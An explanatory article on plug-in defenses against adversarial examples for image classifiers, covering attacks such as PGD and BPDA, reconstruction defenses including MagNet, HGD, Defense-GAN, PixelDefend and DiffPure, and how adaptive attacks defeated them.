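# Plug-in defenses against adversarial examples: input reconstruction, random transformations, and the trade-off between fidelity and diversity

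## What is a plug-in defense, and what does it have to achieve?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label. Someone who can alter the picture first can often find a change that people do not notice but that turns a correct label into a wrong one. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. A plug-in defense is a processing step that an operator puts in front of an already trained classifier to undo such changes without changing the classifier. Some plug-in defenses clean the picture, for instance by denoising or compressing it. Others apply random rotations, shifts or blurs and combine the classifier's outputs.

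### How an attacker builds an adversarial example

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an altered image that is close to the original under some measure of distance and that the classifier gets wrong. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern to a photograph, and Google's image classifier GoogLeNet changed its answer from "panda" to "gibbon". The pattern had a strength of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the example.

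Attackers search for such a pattern by adapting the method used to train classifiers. A loss L measures how badly the classifier's output fits the true label y. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to y. During training, developers compute how L changes with each weight and adjust the weights to reduce L. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to increase L, using the input gradient ∇ₓL, which lists how L changes with each pixel value.

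A perturbation budget, ε, limits how much an attacker may change an image's pixels. Under the L-infinity norm, ε is the largest change allowed to any single pixel value, so ε = 8/255 lets every value change by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 gives an L2 length of 1.74. An L2 budget of 0.5 is much tighter, allowing the attacker to change every value by just over 2/255 or a single value by half its range.

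The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of their work. Each step is

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)) )

where α is the step size, the sign function keeps only the direction in which each pixel should move, and Π pulls any pixel that has left the budget back to its edge. The attack of Goodfellow and colleagues is a single step of size ε.

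As an example, let x = (0.50, 0.50, 0.80) be a picture with three pixels, and let the classifier compute the score 4x₁ − 6x₂ + 2x₃ − 0.5, answering "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" otherwise. The score is 0.1, which a logistic function converts into a probability of 0.525 for "cat", giving a loss of 0.644. The input gradient is (−1.90, +2.85, −0.95), so the attacker lowers the first and third pixels and raises the second. After one step of size α = 2/255, the picture is (0.492, 0.508, 0.792), the score is 0.006 and the loss is 0.690. A second step lowers the score to −0.088, which changes the answer to "dog". Two more steps use up a budget of 8/255 and lower the score to −0.276. Π would completely undo a fifth step.

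Each step lowers the score by α times the sum of the weights' magnitudes, 4 + 6 + 2, because the change to every pixel lowers the score. Real images are so vulnerable because these small effects add up over many pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that for a linear model with n inputs and an average weight magnitude m, the score moves by εmn, which grows with n while the largest change to any pixel stays at ε. With 3,072 inputs and weights averaging only 0.01, a budget of 8/255 shifts the score by 0.96. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out. In their test on handwritten digits, a logistic regression that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error reached 99% error under the sign attack at ε = 0.25, on images that people could still read easily.

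### The two demands

A plug-in defense applies a processing step t to an image x before the classifier f sees it, so the defended system computes f(t(x)). The step has to preserve clean accuracy, the share of images the system labels correctly when nobody attacks. It also has to remove the attacker's effect, which researchers measure as robust accuracy, the share labeled correctly under a stated attack with a stated budget. Either goal is easy to meet alone. A t that does nothing preserves clean accuracy. If t instead replaces every image with the same grey square, the attacker has no influence, but the system labels only 10% of images correctly when there are ten equally common classes.

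The three-pixel classifier shows how the demands interact. Let t be a crude blur that replaces each of the first two pixels with their average. It leaves the picture (0.50, 0.50, 0.80) unchanged. When the attacker's perturbation, (−8, +8, −8)/255, is added to the picture, the blur cancels the first two changes, the score is 0.037, and the answer is "cat" again.

But an attacker who knows about the blur will choose a different perturbation. Substituting t into f gives the score −x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ − 0.5, which is another linear classifier with a different gradient. The best perturbation against it is (+8, +8, −8)/255, which lowers the score to −0.025 and changes the label to dog. Any deterministic t, however elaborate, likewise combines with f into one fixed function h(x) = f(t(x)), which has its own loss and its own adversarial examples. *Diversity-enhanced reconstruction as plug-in defenders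 against adversarial perturbations* (Pang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about early denoising defenses. Athalye and colleagues note that when t is smooth and differentiable, following the gradient through the combined network is often enough to defeat the defense.

The blur cut the largest shift the attacker can cause from 96/255 to 32/255, so pictures that the blur leaves unchanged, and whose scores lie between 0.13 and 0.38, are now safe against any attacker at this budget. But the blur also destroyed information. It lowered the score of the picture (0.70, 0.50, 0.80) from 0.9, a far more confident "cat" than the first picture, to −0.1, so the defended system gets this picture wrong even with no attacker present.

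That loss is a loss of fidelity, which is how well the processed input keeps what the classifier needs. Researchers measure it by clean accuracy or by reconstruction error, the difference between the processed picture and the original. In a defense that uses several transformations, diversity is how far their attack gradients point in different directions, regardless of how different the processed pictures look. The blurred and unblurred versions of (0.50, 0.50, 0.80) are identical, for example, but an attacker would lower the first pixel against one and raise it against the other. Defenders use several transformations in the hope that a perturbation that suits one will therefore do little against another. Pang and colleagues say the field faces a trade-off between fidelity and diversity, since a t whose output stays close to its input also tends to leave the attacker's gradient close to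 what it was.

### Why operators want a plug-in

Pang and colleagues prefer to put a module in front of the classifier because retraining a deployed model takes computing time and may interrupt the service, and attacks keep improving in the meantime. *Rapid Plug-in Defenders* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) considers an especially difficult case, in which an attack is already under way and the classifier is hard to retrain, perhaps because engineers pruned it before release to make it faster. The operator has a few adversarial examples, all from one attack method, and wants protection before a long training run could finish.

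Their module, CeTaD, is a transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) already trained on text or images. It processes the image, adds its output to the original, and passes the sum to the unchanged classifier. Tuning changes only the module's 36,864 normalisation parameters, and on CIFAR-10 it used ten adversarial images. The undefended classifier scored 93.75% on clean images and 0% on attacked ones. With a module built on the language model BERT and tuned for 14 minutes, it scored 68.75% on clean images and 44.34% on attacked ones. With one built on ViT, an image model, it scored higher on clean images (82.81%) but lower on attacked ones (30.27%).

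So the speed advantage is real, but it comes with a large loss of 25 points of clean accuracy, which may be justified in an emergency but probably not in ordinary service. Plug-ins are also attractive because one module might serve many classifiers, but this held up only partly. A BERT module that Wu and colleagues tuned for a ViT classifier on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, worked well when they moved it to a ViT classifier on CIFAR-10, with 51.17% accuracy under attack. With a convolutional network on the same CIFAR-10 images, accuracy under attack was only 7.42%, below the 10% expected from guessing.

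### What the attacker knows

All of these figures depend on what the attacker can see. Four cases cover most of the literature.

| Attacker | Has | Does |
|---|---|---|
| Grey-box | The classifier f, without the defense's parameters | Follows the gradient of f(x) and ignores t |
| White-box | Both f and t, and the distribution of any random draws, but not the draws made at test time | Attacks f(t(x)) as a whole |
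| Transfer | A similar system of their own, and no access to the target | Attacks their own system and sends the result to the target |
| Query | The target's outputs only | Tries changes and keeps those that hurt |

The white-box definition comes from Athalye and colleagues. Excluding the test-time draws matters for random defenses, because an attacker who could predict each draw would face a deterministic classifier. In the transfer setting of *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the attacker gets no parameters, gradients or query answers from the target. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defense.

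Results from Mądry and colleagues illustrate how much the attacker's knowledge matters. Their hardened CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on clean images. Under seven steps of PGD at ε = 8/255, it scored 50.0% when the attacker used the network's own gradients, 64.2% when the attacker used an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when the attacker used a copy trained only on ordinary images.

CeTaD's 44.34% is a grey-box figure, because Wu and colleagues computed the adversarial examples on the classifier without the module, and the three-pixel blur also passed a grey-box test.

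### Telling protection from a failed attack

Even a white-box test can mislead, because it measures robust accuracy only against the attack used. Suppose t rounds pixel values to a few coarse levels. Very small changes to the input usually leave the output of t unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD makes no progress. The measured robust accuracy would be excellent, yet adversarial examples may be plentiful, because a small change can still push a pixel near a rounding threshold to the next level. Apparent robustness that exists because the attack's gradients are uninformative is called gradient masking.

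Athalye and colleagues list signs that a defense relies on obfuscated gradients. One-step attacks may outperform iterative ones, or black-box attacks may outperform white-box ones. Random sampling within the perturbation budget may find adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks missed. Attack success may fail to rise as the budget grows, or may stay below 100% with an unlimited budget, even though an attacker who can change anything can always win. They examined nine defenses from one 2018 conference, all with claims of white-box robustness, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and one in part. Their techniques included backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which uses a differentiable stand-in for the defense when computing gradients, and expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages over many random draws.

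This experience led to AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, which Croce and Hein introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). Two are versions of PGD with different losses. FAB looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and Square Attack makes 5,000 random-search queries without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, so a defense that just masks its gradients must still withstand Square Attack. AutoAttack is best suited to deterministic classifiers, which is a limitation because many plug-in defenses rely on randomness.

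### The yardstick: adversarial training

The main alternative to a plug-in is to change the classifier. Adversarial training feeds a model adversarial examples during training until it labels them correctly. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of the average, over training images, of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attack, which they approximated on CIFAR-10 with seven steps of PGD. The outer part adjusts the weights θ to resist whatever the attack found. A weak inner attack is not enough, because at large budgets, networks trained on one-step examples learned to handle those examples but had no robustness to PGD. The network they trained with seven-step PGD kept 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step white-box PGD attack, which is close to CeTaD's figure but much harder to achieve.

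Results have improved a lot since. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks models by the best known estimate of their robust accuracy, which is the AutoAttack result or a lower figure where a better attack has produced one. In April 2026, its top model on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. That model is a very large network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. On the same list, the 2017 approach of Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% robust accuracy, and an ordinary network has 0% robust accuracy and 94.78% clean accuracy.

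The robust model at the top of the list is much larger than the ordinary one, so comparing their clean accuracies understates how much accuracy is lost to robustness. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models of the same architecture and finds that the robust ones have 4.8 to 7.8 points lower clean accuracy. A plug-in that lowers clean accuracy by 25 points is still much worse.

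MeanSparse, which took second place on the list, is an add-on that inserts an extra operation into the leading network after training. With it, the network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 75.28%, more than 1.5 percentage points higher than without it. An attack using BPDA then lowered this to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's score. Most random plug-in defenses are not on the list, because RobustBench does not normally accept models that use randomness or run an optimisation loop when they classify. Its maintainers say such defenses often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness, but they make an exception for those with provable guarantees.

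## How does reconstruction try to remove an adversarial perturbation?

Reconstruction defenses start from the fact that natural images are very rare among possible inputs. Almost any random list of 3,072 numbers, the length of a CIFAR-10 image, looks like coloured static. Researchers often picture natural images as a thin curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible inputs. A classifier trains only on images from that surface, so training does little to determine its outputs elsewhere. On this account, an adversarial perturbation pushes an image off the surface, into a region where the classifier is unreliable, and reconstruction moves it back to a nearby natural image.

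In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) found some evidence that adversarial perturbations move images off the surface where natural images lie. They trained PixelCNN, a network that assigns a probability to any image, on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and tested it on adversarial examples from four attacks at ε = 8/255. It typically assigned these examples probabilities several orders of magnitude lower than those of ordinary test images, although it had been trained without the attacks or the classifier. But random noise of the same size also made images less probable, and it lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 92% to 87%, while an iterative attack lowered it to 0%. So an image can leave the surface without fooling the classifier. The attacker must also change the image in a direction to which the classifier is sensitive, and a defense might work by disrupting that change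 even if it never restores the original picture.

Reconstruction can also fail because it has only the attacked image to work from, and the natural image nearest to it may show something different from the original.

### Compression and smoothing

The simplest reconstructions apply fixed rules, most of which assume that neighbouring pixels in a natural image have similar values. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested five transformations on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. Two of these, JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, are deterministic. JPEG compression, run at quality 75 out of 100, coarsely stores the fine detail in each small block of the image. Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to 3 bits, which leaves eight levels about 36 apart on the 0–255 scale.

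Rounding is a weak defense because it doesn't reduce the average change to a pixel. Suppose the rounded values are 36 apart and an attacker raises a pixel by 8. If pixel values are spread evenly, the change crosses a rounding threshold about 22% of the time, raising the rounded value by 36, and disappears otherwise. The average change is therefore still 8, and a classifier that adds up small effects over thousands of pixels is affected about as much as before.

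The other three transformations are random. One cuts 30 random crops from the image, enlarges them and averages the classifier's predictions. Another, total-variation minimisation, drops each pixel with probability 0.5 and then looks for the smoothest image z that fits the remaining ones:

min over z of ‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

Here M is 1 for the pixels that remain and 0 for the others, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and TV(z), the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A larger λ gives a smoother image.

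Image quilting goes furthest, since it builds a new image entirely from patches of clean images. For each small patch of the input, the algorithm finds the K most similar patches in a database of a million 5 × 5 patches from training photographs and picks one at random. It then joins the chosen patches along seams that hide their edges. The defense is random with K = 10 but deterministic with K = 1, which Guo and colleagues used in some experiments. No pixel that the attacker changed reaches the classifier, though the attacker still influences which patches the algorithm picks.

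Guo and colleagues first tested an ordinary ResNet-50, which classified 76% of clean images correctly, against four attacks that were not adapted to the transformations. Without a defense, the attacks succeeded on nearly every image. The network classified 40–60% of the attacked images correctly with random crops, and 30–40% with total-variation minimisation or quilting. Quilting worked almost as well against stronger perturbations as against weaker ones, but it severely reduced accuracy on clean images.

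Guo and colleagues claimed that their best defense eliminated 60% of strong grey-box attacks and 90% of strong black-box attacks. For the 90% figure, they retrained the network on transformed images, so the defense was no longer strictly a plug-in, and they computed the attacks on the ordinary network. When they computed new attacks on the retrained networks, which still ignored the transformations, accuracy was between 31% and 50% with the three random methods and lower with JPEG and bit-depth reduction. They believed that an attacker who knew about quilting or total-variation minimisation would still struggle, because both methods are random and hard to differentiate. They left attacks designed for these defenses to future work.

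### Trained denoisers

A trained denoiser uses a network fitted to data instead of fixed rules. In MagNet (Meng and Chen, 2017), this network is an autoencoder, trained to reproduce its input. Meng and Chen trained it only on normal images, so they expected it to copy natural patterns well and adversarial patterns badly. One type of detector rejects an image x if the reconstruction error ‖x − ae(x)‖ exceeds a threshold, where ae(x) is the autoencoder's output. Another type compares the classifier's outputs on x and ae(x). If an image passes, a reformer sends ae(x) to the classifier in place of x. The detectors are meant to catch large perturbations and the reformer to remove small ones.

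MagNet's reported scores on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, were above 99% for nine of ten attacks. On CIFAR-10 they ranged from 76% to 100%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 90.6% to 86.8%. One of the ten attacks, the L2 version of Carlini and Wagner's, searches for a small change that flips the label. It reduced the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 0%, and MagNet raised the score to 93.7%. But these scores count a rejected adversarial image as a success, so they are not robust accuracies of f(t(x)). The attacks also targeted only the classifier, without MagNet.

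Meng and Chen also tested an attacker who knows the autoencoder. With the detectors removed and the attack computed through the reformer, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was practically zero. They then trained eight autoencoders, with a loss term that rewarded differences between them, and picked one at random for each test. An attack on one autoencoder usually failed on the other seven, where accuracy was above 90%. Because an attacker who targets a single autoencoder guesses wrong seven times out of eight, overall accuracy was about 81%. Meng and Chen did not test an attack on all eight together, and they acknowledged that their good results might reflect weak attacks. Carlini and Wagner soon argued that this was the case in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017).

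An autoencoder trained on pixels has another weakness, which shows up even when the attacker ignores it. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, trained denoisers on pairs of clean and attacked ImageNet pictures. They began with the obvious loss, the pixel difference between the denoised picture x̂ and the clean picture x. One denoiser was an autoencoder, which squeezes the picture through a narrow middle layer and loses detail. The other was a U-net, which has extra connections that carry detail around the bottleneck, and which estimates the perturbation and subtracts it from the input. They then trained the U-net with a different loss:

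L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖

where f_l(x) is the output of the classifier's layer l. The classifier's own weights stay fixed. Liao and colleagues called the result a high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD). In their preferred version, l is the layer of logits, the raw class scores before the classifier turns them into probabilities. The results below are for attacks with ε = 16/255 on the classifier alone.

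| Denoiser | Pixel error after attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0437 | 76.7% | 14.4% |
| Autoencoder, pixel loss | 0.0360 | 58.3% | 36.7% |
| U-net, pixel loss | 0.0164 | 75.3% | 13.8% |
| U-net, logit loss (HGD) | Higher than with no denoiser | 76.2% | 69.2% |

The U-net trained with the pixel loss removed more than 60% of the pixel error but did not improve accuracy. Liao and colleagues found why by measuring the error at each layer of the classifier. The remaining error was small at the input but grew from layer to layer, an effect they called error amplification. At the top layer, it was close to the error caused by the full attack.

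For the earlier linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, a denoiser that removes 60% of every pixel's change cuts the shift in the score only from 0.96 to 0.39, because the remaining change still points in the direction the attacker chose. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the score by only 0.007. A pixel loss penalises both kinds of error equally, while a loss on the logits penalises the kind that shifts the score.

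HGD's outputs contained more pixel noise than the attacked images did. Liao and colleagues concluded that HGD partly cancels the adversarial perturbation and partly adds a perturbation of its own that makes the picture easier to classify. Low reconstruction error in pixels is therefore poor evidence that a denoiser protects a classifier.

The denoiser transferred well between classifiers: one trained with Inception V3 gave a ResNet 71.7% accuracy under the same attacks, against 72.9% for one trained with the ResNet itself. An entry based on the method also placed first among 107 teams in a 2017 competition organised by Google Brain, where it was tested on 156 submitted attacks. That entry averaged four defended classifiers, two of which had already had adversarial training, so the denoiser was not solely responsible for the win. Liao and colleagues called the attacks behind the 69.2% result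 white-box, but noted that "oblivious" was more accurate because the attacker did not take the denoiser into account. In the terms used here the result is grey-box, and it did not hold under later attacks on the whole system.

### Searching for a nearby natural image

A denoiser produces its answer in one pass, with no guarantee that the output is a natural image. Defenses based on generative models try to enforce this more directly. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used a generative adversarial network, whose generator G turns a short list of random numbers z into an image. They trained it on clean images and then replaced each input x by the closest image that the generator can produce:

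z* = argmin over z of ‖G(z) − x‖²

The classifier receives G(z*). If G can produce only natural-looking digits, G(z*) is a natural-looking digit whatever the attacker added to the input. There is no formula for z*, so the defense searches for it by gradient descent, typically with 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points, and keeps the best result.

When Samangouei and colleagues increased the number of search steps, accuracy on clean images improved, but accuracy on attacked images eventually fell. The search minimises the distance to the attacked image, so a flexible enough generator will begin to reproduce parts of the perturbation.

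For MNIST they claimed between 91.6% and 98.9% accuracy under white-box attacks, including one-step attacks at ε = 0.3, where the undefended classifiers often scored below 5%. They reasoned that the search protects the system because an attacker would have to backpropagate through all 200 steps. Their results give some reason to doubt this. One classifier was 98.8% accurate under the white-box one-step attack but only 91% to 93% accurate against attackers who had trained a substitute network and knew neither the classifier nor the defense. Black-box attacks that succeed more often than white-box ones are a sign of obfuscated gradients. The method also depends on how well the generator covers the data. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, accuracy under the substitute attack at the same ε was between 37% and 61%.

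PixelDefend, the defense that Song and colleagues built on PixelCNN, needs no separate generator. It looks for the most probable image within a fixed distance of the input:

max over x* of p(x*), subject to ‖x* − x‖∞ ≤ ε_defend

PixelCNN computes p as a product of conditional probabilities, one for each colour value given all the values before it. An exact search is not feasible, so PixelDefend goes through the image one value at a time, choosing the most probable value in the allowed range. If a value is 120 and ε_defend is 16, it chooses the most probable value between 104 and 136. ε_defend needs to exceed the attacker's budget, or the defense may fail to undo the attack. But a very large ε_defend would turn every input into the same highly probable picture.

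PixelDefend with ε_defend = 16 raised an ordinary ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0% to 46% under the strongest attack tested at ε = 8/255, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%. The abstract's higher figure of 70% comes from an adversarially trained network combined with a version of PixelDefend that leaves sufficiently probable images unchanged. Song and colleagues set that probability threshold using knowledge of the possible attacks.

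PixelDefend describes an attempt to attack the whole system. The gradients vanished during backpropagation through the long chain of pixel decisions, and ten hours of computing produced 100 images identical to the originals. The paper took this as evidence that adversarial examples for the whole system are hard to find in general, and invited others to try. Within months, Athalye and colleagues reduced the defense's accuracy under attack from 46% to 9%.

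### Long-run sampling from an energy-based model

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, replaced the search for a single best image with a long random walk. Their defense uses an energy-based model, a network U that assigns one number to each image, with p(x) proportional to exp(−U(x)). Natural images have low energy. Starting from the input, the defense repeats the Langevin update:

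X_{k+1} = X_k − (τ²/2) · ∇U(X_k) + τ · Z_k

The gradient term moves the image towards lower energy, and Z_k is fresh Gaussian noise. The step size τ controls both.

The noise gradually removes every trace of the starting image, including the perturbation. If the walk ran forever, it would also lose the class, so a cat could become a truck. In practice, the walk tends to stay for a long time in one low-energy region, where the pictures look alike, before it crosses into another. The defense has to run the walk long enough to remove the perturbation but stop it before the class changes.

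Hill and colleagues tested walks of different lengths on CIFAR-10. Walks of up to 100 steps gave almost no robustness, and the benefit levelled off at about 2,000 steps. They settled on 1,500. Walks this long require a model that still produces realistic pictures at the end, but energy-based models usually produce realistic pictures after a short walk and garish, oversaturated ones after a long walk. Hill and colleagues corrected this by adding a second phase of training with a different optimiser and a low learning rate.

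The walk lowered clean accuracy from 95.3% to 84.1%. When PGD attacked the classifier alone at ε = 8/255, accuracy was 0% without the defense and 78.9% with it. Hill and colleagues then ran an adaptive attack combining EOT with BPDA, which computed gradients as if the walk were the identity and left the image unchanged. Accuracy fell to 54.9%, still above the 45.8% they list for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, although that figure comes from a different attack. They presented their method as the first to secure an ordinarily trained classifier after training. Their claim had better support than most earlier ones because the attack took account of the defense, but BPDA with the identity only roughly approximates the true gradient.

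The defense also takes a lot of computation. One walk can give the wrong label by chance, so the system averages the classifier's logits over many replicates, which are independent walks from the same input. For borderline images, Hill and colleagues found 10 replicates too few and about 150 enough. At 1,500 steps each, 150 walks require 225,000 gradient computations to classify one small image.

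### Diffusion purification

Reconstruction can use a diffusion model, which is a network trained to estimate the Gaussian noise added to clean images at many different strengths. The model normally generates pictures by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie et al., 2022) introduced DiffPure, which instead adds a limited amount of noise to the attacked image and then uses the model to remove it.

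The forward part takes a single formula:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · z

where z is standard Gaussian noise and ᾱ_t falls from 1, for no noise, towards 0 as t increases. DiffPure stops at a chosen level t*. The reverse part then goes back one step at a time. In the common discrete form of a diffusion model, each step is

x_{t−1} = ( x_t − β_t / √(1 − ᾱ_t) · n(x_t, t) ) / √(1 − β_t) + σ_t · z′

where n is the network's estimate of the noise, β_t is the noise variance that forward step t added, and z′ is a little fresh noise of strength σ_t. The estimate comes from a network that has seen only natural images with Gaussian noise. The hope is that it will treat the remains of a perturbation as more noise and remove them too.

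To illustrate, we can use a perturbation of 8/255 and a noise level of ᾱ = 0.9. Diffusion models usually store pixel values between −1 and 1, so the perturbation is 0.063 per value. The formula scales it down to 0.060 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.316. On the 0–255 scale, the perturbation is 7.6 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 40, so the noise hides the perturbation in any single pixel.

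The noise is too weak to hide the perturbation over the whole picture. The perturbation changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image in one coordinated pattern with a total length of 3.3, while the noise along that pattern has a standard deviation of only 0.316. Someone who had both the clean and the attacked picture could therefore tell which of them lay under the noise, with an error rate of about one in ten million. For the noise to match the perturbation along this pattern, ᾱ would have to fall to about 0.08. The picture would then keep only 28% of its contrast, and the noise would be more than three times as strong as what remained of a fully bright pixel. At moderate noise levels, the defense therefore depends on the reverse steps to remove what is left of the perturbation.

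*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) similarly describes the choice of t*, which sets the noise level, as a trade-off between robustness and fidelity. Adding more noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together, but adding too much removes content that the classifier needs.

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with several types of classifier on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebA-HQ, a dataset of faces. They attacked it with AutoAttack, BPDA with EOT, and StAdv, which shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values. They also used the adjoint method to compute gradients through the entire purification process. They reported that DiffPure largely outperformed the best earlier defenses, including adversarial training. These 2022 results suggested that a plug-in had overtaken the methods that retrain the classifier, but stronger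 attacks later overturned that conclusion. Nie and colleagues also acknowledged that purification is too slow for real-time use and takes longer as t* increases, and that DiffPure can't handle colour-related corruptions because diffusion models are sensitive to colour.

Later designs tried to avoid the trade-off between too much noise and too little. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) describes adding enough noise to bury the perturbation, then using the attacked image to guide the reverse steps so that the result stays close to the input. But the attacked image still contains the perturbation, so strong guidance risks restoring it, much as too many search steps do in Defense-GAN. Another design, MimicDiffusion, tries to make the reverse steps follow the path they would have taken from a clean input. Guidance had become the focus of research by 2024, but according to *Random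 Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024), the field still lacked basic recommendations for configuring and evaluating such methods.

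## Why can an attacker still get a useful gradient through a reconstruction?

A reconstruction and the classifier behind it form one function, f(t(x)), and an attacker wants to know how the loss changes with each pixel of the original input x. If t is differentiable, the chain rule gives an exact answer:

∇ₓL(f(t(x)), y) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z), y), with z = t(x)

The second factor is the classifier's ordinary input gradient, computed at the reconstructed image z. J(x) is the Jacobian of t, a table of how much each output pixel value changes with each input pixel value. For a CIFAR-10 image this table has more than nine million entries, but the attacker doesn't need to construct it. Backpropagation computes the product layer by layer, as it does in training, and a trained denoiser just adds a few layers to the front of the network.

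### Reconstructions that are neural networks

HGD, the denoiser trained on the classifier's logits, had kept 69.2% accuracy at ε = 16/255 against attacks on the classifier alone. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran standard PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together, using the code and model that Liao and colleagues had released. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0% at 4/255, a quarter of the earlier budget. The attack also succeeded every time when it was targeted, which is harder because the attacker picks the wrong class in advance.

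Athalye and Carlini also objected that Liao and colleagues had tested against an "oblivious" attacker, a category they said was never meant as a standard to aim for. Carlini had helped define it in earlier work to show that some defenses fail even against an extremely weak attacker. A serious attacker would at least consider that a system might have a defense.

Carlini and Wagner's *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* breaks APE-GAN, a reconstruction network trained to turn adversarial examples back into clean images, in a similar way. The attack has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change, measured by L2 length, that produces a chosen wrong label. It succeeded on every image with or without APE-GAN. The defense raised the average change needed from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10, and only from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST. The attacked images were on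 average 4.3 away from the originals before reconstruction and 5.8 away after it, so the reconstruction enlarged the perturbation it should have removed.

MagNet was a harder target because its designers assumed that the attacker would not know the autoencoders' parameters, and the defense picks one autoencoder at random. Carlini and Wagner respected that assumption. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and looked for one small change that would fool all of them:

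minimise ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · Σⱼ ℓ(Rⱼ(x′)) + d · Σⱼ max(Dⱼ(x′) − τⱼ, 0)

Rⱼ is a reformer, which passes its reconstruction to the classifier, and ℓ is small when the classifier gives that reconstruction the attacker's chosen label. Dⱼ is a detector's score, which adds to the total only if it exceeds the threshold τⱼ. The constants c and d balance the three terms. Carlini and Wagner set their own detectors to reject 1% of clean images, ten times the rate of the defense's detectors, so that the adversarial examples would pass the defense's detectors with some margin.

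These examples fooled the real MagNet in 99% of cases on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average change needed rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. Meng and Chen had concluded that MagNet blocks Carlini's attack completely, but this was true only when the attacker ignored MagNet. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes attacks that get past MagNet even when the attacker doesn't know about it, by keeping the sum of all pixel changes small instead of their L2 length.

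### Standing in for a missing gradient

JPEG compression, rounding and image quilting have no useful derivative, so an attacker cannot get a useful gradient by applying the chain rule through them. Athalye and colleagues call such gradients shattered. They get around the problem with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the real transformation on the forward pass and substitutes a differentiable approximation on the backward pass.

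1. Run the real defense forwards to get z = t(x), and compute the loss of f(z).
2. Backpropagate through the classifier only, which gives g = ∇_z L(f(z), y), the gradient with respect to the reconstructed image.
3. Carry g back to the input through a differentiable stand-in for t. If the stand-in is the identity function, g stays as it is.
4. Move the original image one step in the resulting direction, bring it back inside the budget, and repeat.

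With the identity as the stand-in, the attack becomes

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇_z L(f(z), y)) ), with z = t(xₖ)

BPDA and a grey-box attack both ignore the derivative of t, but a grey-box attack takes the classifier's gradient at xₖ, while BPDA takes it at t(xₖ), the picture that the classifier actually receives. If the reconstruction undoes a change, the BPDA attacker sees that the loss is still low and looks for something that will raise it. Athalye and colleagues found that running the real t on the forward pass was essential in some cases. Against PixelDefend, using the stand-in on both passes was completely ineffective.

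Rounding shows why the method can work where the true gradient is useless. With eight levels, a pixel with the value 122 becomes 109, but if the attacker raises it to 130, it becomes 146. Other pixels can't reach a threshold within the budget, so changing them has no effect. But rounding never reverses the direction of a change, so it is reasonable to push all the pixels in the direction of g.

The stand-in need not be the identity. Thermometer encoding, another defense that Athalye and colleagues examined, replaces each pixel value by a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. They replaced each sharp jump from zero to one by a ramp on the backward pass. The defense's designers had attacked it with a method of their own, which left 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, and the ramp left 0%. (Thermometer encoding is not a plug-in, because the classifier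 has to train on the encoded pixels.)

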